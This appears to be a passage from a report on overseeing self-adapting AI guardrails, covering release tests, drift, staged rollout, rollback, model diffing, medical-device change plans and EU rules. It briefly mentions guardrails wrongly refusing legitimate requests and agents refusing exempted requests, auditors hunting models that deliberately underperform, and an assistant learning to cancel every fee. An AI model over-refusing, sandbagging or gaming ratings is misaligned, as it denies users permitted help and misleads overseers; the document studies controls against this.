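After training, SESG applies an automatic release test, which requires a score of at least 95 on the new threat and a loss of no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Ming and colleagues also mention a "release review", but they don't explain what it covers or whether a person carries it out.

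The release test uses F1 scores, which can hide a large rise in false refusals. For the gambling round, Ming and colleagues compared guardrails trained on different mixtures of data. One scored 98.61 and wrongly blocked 1.5% of legitimate test requests, while another scored 94.00 and blocked 8.0%. An update that moved a guardrail from the first result to the second would lower its score by 4.61 points, and it could pass the test even though false refusals on that topic had become more than five times as common. A separate limit on false refusals would prevent this.

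### Small losses that add up

The release test also has a moving baseline. Each new version becomes the standard for the next, so a guardrail can lose a few points in every round without ever failing. If $F_i$ is the score of version *i* on some test, the largest total loss after *n* rounds is:

$$F_0 - F_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (F_{i-1} - F_i) \le 5n$$

SESG permits a loss of up to 5 points on a test in each round, and these losses can accumulate. After six rounds, the score on a test used since version 0 could fall by 30 points. The score on Classical Chinese, which the guardrail learned in the first round, could fall by 25 points over the next five. Sangfor dealt with 14 threats this way between April and June 2026, and 14 losses of 5 points would total 70.

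The published results show no such fall. The score for classical Chinese dropped the most from its level when first learned, from 96.65 in version 1 to 95.23 in version 4, then recovered to 96.24 by version 6. No other learned threat's score fell by as much as one point. The test allows large cumulative losses, but SESG seems to have prevented them by retraining on all earlier threats.

The score on OpenAIM, a general test of content moderation, had a larger temporary drop, from 77.75 to 73.76 in the gambling round, before rising to 76.95 in the next. Ming and colleagues don't say whether the release test covers general benchmarks like this one, but a four-point drop would pass. Three such drops in a row would also pass, leaving the guardrail 12 points worse.

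To keep losses from adding up across updates, the developer compares every version with one approved version, the baseline, and sets a limit on the total loss. For general tests, the baseline can be version 0. For a new threat, it should be the first version that learned to handle the threat, because version 0 may have been so poor that almost any later version would look good by comparison. Version 0 scored only 21.56 on territorial misinformation, for example. The developer should still compare each version with the previous one to help identify the update that caused a problem.

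A moving baseline suits automated testing tools. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that compares each new text classifier with the last accepted version. The tool tests pairs of requests, an original and a reworded one, where the rewording should affect the answer in a known way. For example, two wordings of the question about driving without a toll tag should get the same verdict. This can reveal unstable behaviour that a test with one wording would miss. But the comparison leaves out any pair whose original request is misclassified by either the new or the last accepted classifier. If a new guardrail started refusing the tag question, that pair would drop out, so a developer would need a separate test for ordinary mistakes.

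A fixed baseline also needs occasional updates. If a company decides to allow questions that its system used to refuse, the correct new answers will be measured as drift from the old baseline. A person should then approve a new baseline and record the reason. If the system could reset the baseline by itself, the baseline would become a moving one again.

### How many requests a test needs

A release test can also miss a problem because it contains too few requests. Suppose the toll-road assistant wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, and the developer wants to notice if the rate rises to 1.5%. Wrongful refusals would increase by half, but a test with 1,000 legitimate requests would contain only about five more of them.

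Suppose also that the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. With a separate random sample for each version, and with $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the old and new rates, the number of legitimate requests needed per version is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.0247}{0.005^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

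Slater tested SISF's rules on 260 legitimate requests. A sample of that size would contain an average of 2.6 wrongful refusals at the old rate and 3.9 at the new one, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

Testing both versions on the same requests usually reduces the number of requests needed. Most requests get the same verdict from both versions, so the developer can concentrate on those whose verdicts differ. If the update adds new wrongful refusals without correcting any old ones, about 1,600 requests are enough. If it corrects half of the old wrongful refusals and adds enough new ones to bring the rate to 1.5%, the test needs about 4,700. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, using the same requests saves nothing. The developer won't know in advance which case applies, so 7,700 requests is a safer target.

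Using the same requests also produces a list of every changed verdict, as in the worked example of drift. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper about models that learn to predict how an environment behaves, recommends investigating a newly failed test rather than assuming that the new version is at fault. The label on the test request may be wrong, or the model may give different answers when run twice.

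The requests take time to collect and label, but checking them is fast. SISF's rules need at most about 15 milliseconds per request, so they could process 7,700 in about two minutes. A system could do this before every update, but frequent tests produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 harmless updates have a 64% chance of causing at least one. A system that retrains until it passes may also become too well adapted to the test, so the developer should keep a second set of requests for occasional checks.

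### When fast updates bypass the checks

Makers of security software have long faced this conflict between speed and checking. CrowdStrike sells software that looks for attacks on companies' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But files describing attackers' latest behaviour skipped these stages so that customers would get them quickly.

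On 19 July 2024, a file of this second kind made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The withdrawal kept the file from reaching more machines but didn't repair those already affected. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

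CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the program, which supplied 20 inputs for the files to check, and the files' definition, which listed 21. Early tests didn't reveal the mismatch because the test files accepted any value for the 21st input. Four files released in March and April worked for the same reason. One of the July files was the first to look for a particular value there, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing input. An automatic validator had approved the file because it was also built to expect 21 inputs.

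CrowdStrike released the file partly because earlier files had worked and partly because it trusted the validator. The same reasoning would be risky for learned rules, because even 239 harmless rules are weak evidence that the 240th will be harmless.

The outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 involved more automation. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explained that an automatic process rebuilt the model's list of features, the traits it uses to recognise bots, every few minutes and sent it to the whole network. The company wanted fast updates because attackers change their methods quickly.

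That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the process began to produce lists with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 features and allowed at most 200. The new lists exceeded that limit and made the software fail. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so the process produced a good list on some runs and a bad one on others. The network kept recovering and failing again, so the engineers suspected an attack. They took about three hours to stop the process, restore an earlier list and get most traffic flowing normally.

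Some customers used an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real people. This is closer to what a bad learned rule would do, and a check that looked only for crashes would have missed the problem.

The failures are relevant because in both cases a fast channel delivered new data to a protective system without the checks that a new version of the program would receive, although neither system had learned something wrong from users. Cloudflare now plans to check its own automatically generated files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

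### Staged release

After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing the fast files in stages too. A small group of machines receives a new file first, and larger groups follow if nothing goes wrong. Between stages, the company waits and looks for crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

Trying a new version on a small share of requests can reveal crashes within minutes, but a small rise in false refusals takes longer to find. If a guardrail handles 100,000 legitimate requests a day and the developer tries the new version on 1% of them, collecting a sample of 7,700 requests would take nearly eight days. People would still have to decide which refusals were wrong.

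A faster method is to run the new version on all live requests while the old version still makes the decisions, and to record every disagreement. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of 100,000 daily requests, that is 500 cases. Reviewers could read a random sample of these, as they would with blocked requests. The trial would also include new kinds of requests that the reference set doesn't contain.

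### Restoring an earlier version

Cloudflare recovered by restoring an old list, but the fault was in the database that produced the lists. If the automatic process had continued, it would have replaced the good list with another bad one. A developer who rolls back a self-adapting system therefore also has to stop the learning process, or the system may relearn the same error.

To find out why a system learned a bad lesson, an operator also needs a record of everything that affects its learning. For SISF, this would include the rules, the judge's instructions and the versions of the OpenAI models that judge answers and write rules. Slater warns that OpenAI could change how those models behave. Without a record, an operator might blame the rules for a problem that began when the judge changed.

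SESG makes rollback easier by starting each round of training from the original base model, using the training examples from all rounds so far. Ming and colleagues say this allows Sangfor to discard a bad round "with no residue". If each version started from the previous version's weights, a mistake in round 3 could remain in versions 4, 5 and 6. One passage in their paper describes training as starting from the current guardrail, but according to both the detailed method and the training settings, it starts from the base model.

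Discarding the latest round is simple, but removing an older one is harder. Suppose Sangfor discovered after round 6 that round 3 had used bad examples. It could remove them and retrain, which takes about six hours on eight specialised processors. But SESG keeps the examples that are hard for the current guardrail, so the version 3 guardrail also helped determine the training examples for round 4. Some influence of round 3 would therefore remain in the later data, and Sangfor would have to repeat rounds 4 to 6 to remove it completely.

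Stored lessons have a similar problem. SED may merge a bad policy with a good one or write a broader parent policy based on both. Deleting the bad policy wouldn't correct the parent. Membrane's planner looks at existing cells when deciding how to handle a new case, so a bad cell may affect later cells or stop the planner from creating useful ones.

Even SISF's separate rules can affect what the system learns later. While a rule blocks a family of attacks, those attacks don't reach the judge, so SISF writes no other rules about them. If an operator deletes the rule because it is too broad, the fast filter may have no other rule that stops those attacks. The judge will probably catch them and prompt SISF to write new rules, but those may be too broad as well.

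The most complete remedy is to restore the system to its state before the bad lesson, then reprocess all later experience. This requires the company to store that experience, which may include private conversations. It also takes time, and the models that judge incidents and write lessons may give different results on the second run. For a minor error, deleting the lesson and testing the system on the reference set is usually more practical.

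### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

A reference set can only reveal problems with the kinds of request it contains. Researchers are developing more general methods, known as model diffing, for comparing two versions of a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to version control, which lets programmers review what changed in a program without rereading the whole program. The paper's method compares the models' internal representations to look for behaviour that existing tests don't cover.

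*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between two versions of a model. One needs only the versions' answers, while the other also analyses those answers using a separate model's internal features. In the simpler method, both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model describes the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar descriptions into a short list of possible changes. The researchers then checked that list on 500 new prompts.

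Both methods showed that a model trained on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice more generally. The difference appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts, so a small sample could easily have missed it. The methods also detected undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

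But neither method found that another model had learned to assume its users were women. The model rarely revealed this assumption in its answers to the chosen prompts. Kempf and colleagues warn that their evaluation can't measure how many changes the methods miss, and that nobody has tested the methods enough to rely on them alone for a safety audit.

A model's internal scores can reveal changes that don't appear in its answers. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible token a score. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran an original model and a retrained version on the same ordinary web text and compared these scores. For a possible next token *v* after the text *x*, the difference is:

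$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_{\text{new}}(v \mid x) - \ell_{\text{old}}(v \mid x)$$

The method lists the tokens whose scores rise most at each point in the text, then counts which appear most often in those lists. A model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a higher score even when the text is about something else. In models with deliberately planted biases, one pass over the text found words related to about a third of the biases, without questions designed to reveal them.

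Finding a third is useful because people also find this kind of search difficult. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which human teams searched for the effects of 52 planted biases, and some teams failed even after tens of hours. In another exercise, auditors had to find models that were deliberately performing badly on some tasks, and they classified only one of five correctly.

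None of these experiments used a self-adapting guardrail, but the methods might help with one. After Sangfor's gambling round, for example, a reviewer would expect higher scores for words about poker, but higher scores for words about medicine or immigration would be a reason to test those subjects. If the method found nothing unusual, that would be weak evidence of safety, because it can miss most of the changes.

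### What the delay costs

Review is worth the delay when it prevents more harm than it allows. Suppose a new rule would stop *a* attacks a day, review takes *D* days, and each attack that gets through costs *H*. There is a probability *q* that the rule is too broad. If so, it will refuse *r* legitimate requests a day, at a cost of *C* each, until somebody notices after *T* days. If review reliably finds bad rules, and if we ignore the reviewer's time, approval before release is better when:

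$$q\,r\,T\,C > a\,D\,H$$

Suppose reviewing a rule about toll evasion would take one day and allow five attacks, each three times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The delay would do as much harm as 15 wrongful refusals. If the rule had a 10% chance of being too broad, and a broad rule would wrongly refuse 20 customers a day for 30 days, releasing it without review would cause an average of 60 wrongful refusals, so the company should review it first. If the attacks were about weapons and each was 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the delay would do as much harm as 5,000 wrongful refusals, and the company should release the rule immediately.

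A temporary rule can reduce both harms. Suppose the rule takes effect immediately but expires after two days unless a person approves it. With the same figures, it would cause an average of four wrongful refusals and allow no extra attacks while it waited for review. This is better than either alternative for both toll evasion and weapons, provided the reviewers keep up. If they fall behind, useful rules will expire, or they may start approving rules without reading them properly. An attacker could also keep provoking new temporary rules, so the system would need a limit on how many legitimate requests those rules can block in total.

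Temporary rules still need an automatic test before they take effect. CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, so a two-day expiry would have prevented none of the damage. Running a new rule on a few thousand stored requests takes minutes, and few attacks are too urgent for that delay.

For retrained models, the delay from review is often small compared with the time automation has already saved. An extra day of review would roughly double the length of a SESG round, but Sangfor's customers would still get the update sooner than they often did under the old manual process.

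## Can a range of changes be approved in advance?

Reviewers can avoid some of this delay by approving a plan in advance. The plan lists the kinds of change a system may make, the tests each change must pass, and the limits beyond which a person has to decide. The toll-road company might let its guardrail add any rule about toll evasion that passes the tests, but require a person to approve rules about anything else. The reviewers then read one plan instead of hundreds of rules, though a mistake in the plan affects every change made under it.

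### Change plans for medical devices

The most developed version of this idea comes from medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that its maker wants to retrain regularly. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

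The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition. The current edition, as described in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), sets out the same three parts and the same kinds of example as the earlier one.

All the examples are hypothetical. In one, software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms.

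The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, sets out this change and its target. The false alarm rate must fall, while the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will implement them, and whether every device will get the same ones.

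The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and update the devices. Developers can't use the test data for training, and they compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The pass mark is fixed in advance. With *S* for sensitivity, *F* for the false alarm rate and *m* for the margin, the monitor has to meet two conditions:

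$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{original}} > -m \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_{\text{new}} < F_{\text{original}}$$

Both conditions must hold after allowing for chance. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies, the new version detects 89%, and the allowed loss is 3 points. If the difference has a margin of error of 2.5 points, the true loss could be 3.5 points, so the new version fails. If a larger test reduced the margin of error to 1 point, the same result would pass. A guardrail could use the same two conditions, with attacks in place of emergencies and false refusals in place of false alarms. Sangfor's release test uses a single F1 score instead.

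The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. A plan for a guardrail like SISF would also need to assess the combined effect of its rules.

A change can be an improvement and still fall outside the plan. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan includes no way to test it. In another example, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes a planned change but establishes the correct answers for testing by a different method. It probably needs a new application too. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan risks legal action, including seizure of its devices.

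### Devices that keep learning

The guidance also covers devices whose software applies changes automatically. The FDA says only that it will consider plans for them. It notes that they are more complex, suggests limiting what the automatic updates can change, and encourages manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency early.

There is little experience with medical devices that adapt themselves. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't change by themselves. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using change plans. The medical system is a good model of how to write a plan, but it provides little evidence about whether a plan can keep a self-adapting system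 safe.

Guardrails may need a different kind of testing. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can change through their prompts and guardrails as well as their models, and that nobody can test every possible input. The FDA is considering a method based on how clinicians are assessed, with general tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from realistic use. The discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to this method.

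### The European rules

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. Before releasing a system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

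Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance in advance, and described both in the technical documentation. A statement that a guardrail "will learn from attacks" probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't specify what will change or how well the guardrail will work afterwards.

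This exception can involve less outside review than an American change plan. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessments, so a provider could write and approve its own change plan without asking a regulator.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Recruitment is one of the listed high-risk uses, so the system that scores job applications in David C's example would be covered. Suppose its guardrail learns to reject CVs with hidden instructions, but also rejects CVs with an unusual layout common in one country. If the company later trains on accepted CVs, it may reinforce this mistake. The provider has to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain.

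These rules cover a guardrail that is part of a high-risk system or performs a high-risk function itself. They normally wouldn't cover the toll-road assistant, because it explains invoices, and the Act lists road traffic only for AI that serves as a safety component in managing it. If the same company used an AI agent to control traffic signals, the rules would probably cover that agent's guardrail. A company that buys a high-risk system and adds a self-adapting guardrail takes on the provider's legal duties if the addition is a substantial modification.

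These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the existing definition vague, which makes it hard to apply to products built on general-purpose models. A provider can't yet be sure when a learned rule would require a new assessment.

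### What software can prove about a change

For some rules, software can establish the effect of a change without any test requests. Cedar, an open-source language created by Amazon, is designed for rules about who may do what. It refuses a request unless at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Suppose the toll-road assistant can cancel late fees under two rules, and someone edits both:

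| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Permit cancelling a fee if | it is $20 or less | it is $15 or less |
| Forbid cancelling a fee if | the account is under investigation | the account is under investigation and the fee is over $10 |

The lower limit makes the new version look stricter. To check, software translates both versions into logic and searches for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. With *a* for the fee in dollars and *I* for "the account is under investigation", the request would have to satisfy:

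$$\underbrace{(a \le 15) \land \neg(I \land a > 10)}_{\text{new version allows}} \;\land\; \underbrace{\neg\bigl((a \le 20) \land \neg I\bigr)}_{\text{old version refuses}}$$

The first condition limits the fee to $15, so the old version could refuse to let the assistant cancel it only because the account is under investigation. The new version allows the assistant to cancel fees of up to $10 on such accounts. The software would therefore find a case such as a $10 fee on an account under investigation, which the assistant can now cancel but couldn't before.

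If the company restores the old rule about investigations, any request that the new version permits but the old one refused would have to involve an account that both is and isn't under investigation. That is impossible, so the software has proved that no such request exists. Running the check with the versions swapped finds requests that the old version permitted but the new one refuses, such as an $18 fee on an ordinary account. This second check is important because a rule that forbids everything would pass the first.

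The method works because Cedar's rules have exact meanings and the language leaves out features, such as loops, that would make the rules hard to analyse. The proof still depends on the rules being given correct facts. If the company's records wrongly show that an account isn't under investigation, the assistant may cancel a fee it shouldn't.

A rule written in ordinary language doesn't have that kind of exact meaning. "Refuse requests for ways to avoid paying" leaves a model to decide which requests qualify, and a model may refuse requests that a policy exempts, as SED's agents did. A neural network has an exact mathematical form, but it is enormous, and nobody has a formal definition of "a request for help with toll evasion" to check it against. Formal proof is therefore more useful for limiting an agent's actions than for judging what users write. A $20 limit would apply even if the assistant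 had learned from customers' ratings to cancel every fee it could.

### A change plan for a guardrail

The following illustrative plan uses invented figures. It assumes the toll-road company has an approved baseline version and a reference set with 7,700 legitimate requests.

| Part of the plan | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Changes the system may make by itself | Add a rule against a new wording or disguise for toll evasion or payment fraud; narrow a rule it wrote earlier |
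| Changes that need a person's approval | Rules on other subjects; retraining; changes to the judge, the tests or the plan |
| Test for each change | At most 4 new wrongful refusals on the reference set |
| Limits on the total, compared with the baseline | Wrongful refusals stay at or below 1.5%; the attack success rate rises by no more than 1 point |
| What happens at a limit | The system rejects the change, stops learning and alerts the security team |
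| Rollback | Staff can restore any version from the past 30 days, with learning switched off |
| Who is told | The security team sees every change; customer service gets a weekly summary; refused customers can contact a person |

The limit on total wrongful refusals restricts how many rules the system can add before a person has to intervene. If the baseline wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate requests, that is 77 requests, and the limit of 1.5% allows 115, so the system can add 38 wrongful refusals. If each new rule causes up to 4, the system can add at least nine rules, and more if some cause no mistakes or overlap with others. It can also make room for more rules by narrowing old ones.

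An attacker could try to use up this budget by provoking one bad rule after another. The existing protections would keep working, but the system would stop learning, and staff would have to handle the next new attack. This is still better than letting the system become stricter without limit, as long as someone responds to the alert.

### Threats outside the plan

The main objection to approving changes in advance is that the most important threats may be ones nobody foresaw. How serious this problem is depends partly on how broadly the plan defines the permitted changes. Of Sangfor's six rounds of learning, three dealt with new disguises (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical obfuscation) and three with new kinds of harm (gambling and two types of misinformation). A plan that allowed the guardrail to learn any new disguise for a known harm could have covered all three disguises,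 even if its writers had never thought of classical Chinese. The new kinds of harm would have needed a person's decision, which is reasonable because somebody has to define what counts as harmful.

Some new harms need a response before that decision can be made. Suppose people discover they can get the toll-road assistant to reveal where a particular car has been. The plan could allow an emergency rule on any subject, with the two-day expiry described earlier, as long as the rule only blocks requests and passes the usual test for wrongful refusals. The reference set may contain no examples of the new attack, so this test would show whether the rule blocks ordinary customers but not whether it stops the attackers.

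If the system can rewrite a rule each time it expires after two days, the rule is permanent in practice, so the plan should treat a close copy as a renewal that needs approval. An attacker could also wait for a rule to expire over a holiday weekend. For a short list of severe harms, including stalking, the company might instead keep the rule by default until a person removes it.

An emergency rule in a high-risk system could also create a legal problem in Europe, because the definition of a substantial modification doesn't exempt temporary changes. A provider would be wise to describe the emergency procedure and its limits in the original assessment. Repeated emergencies on the same subject mean the plan is out of date, and a person should revise it. The FDA generally expects a new application when a manufacturer changes an authorised plan, which prevents the manufacturer from widening its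 own permissions.
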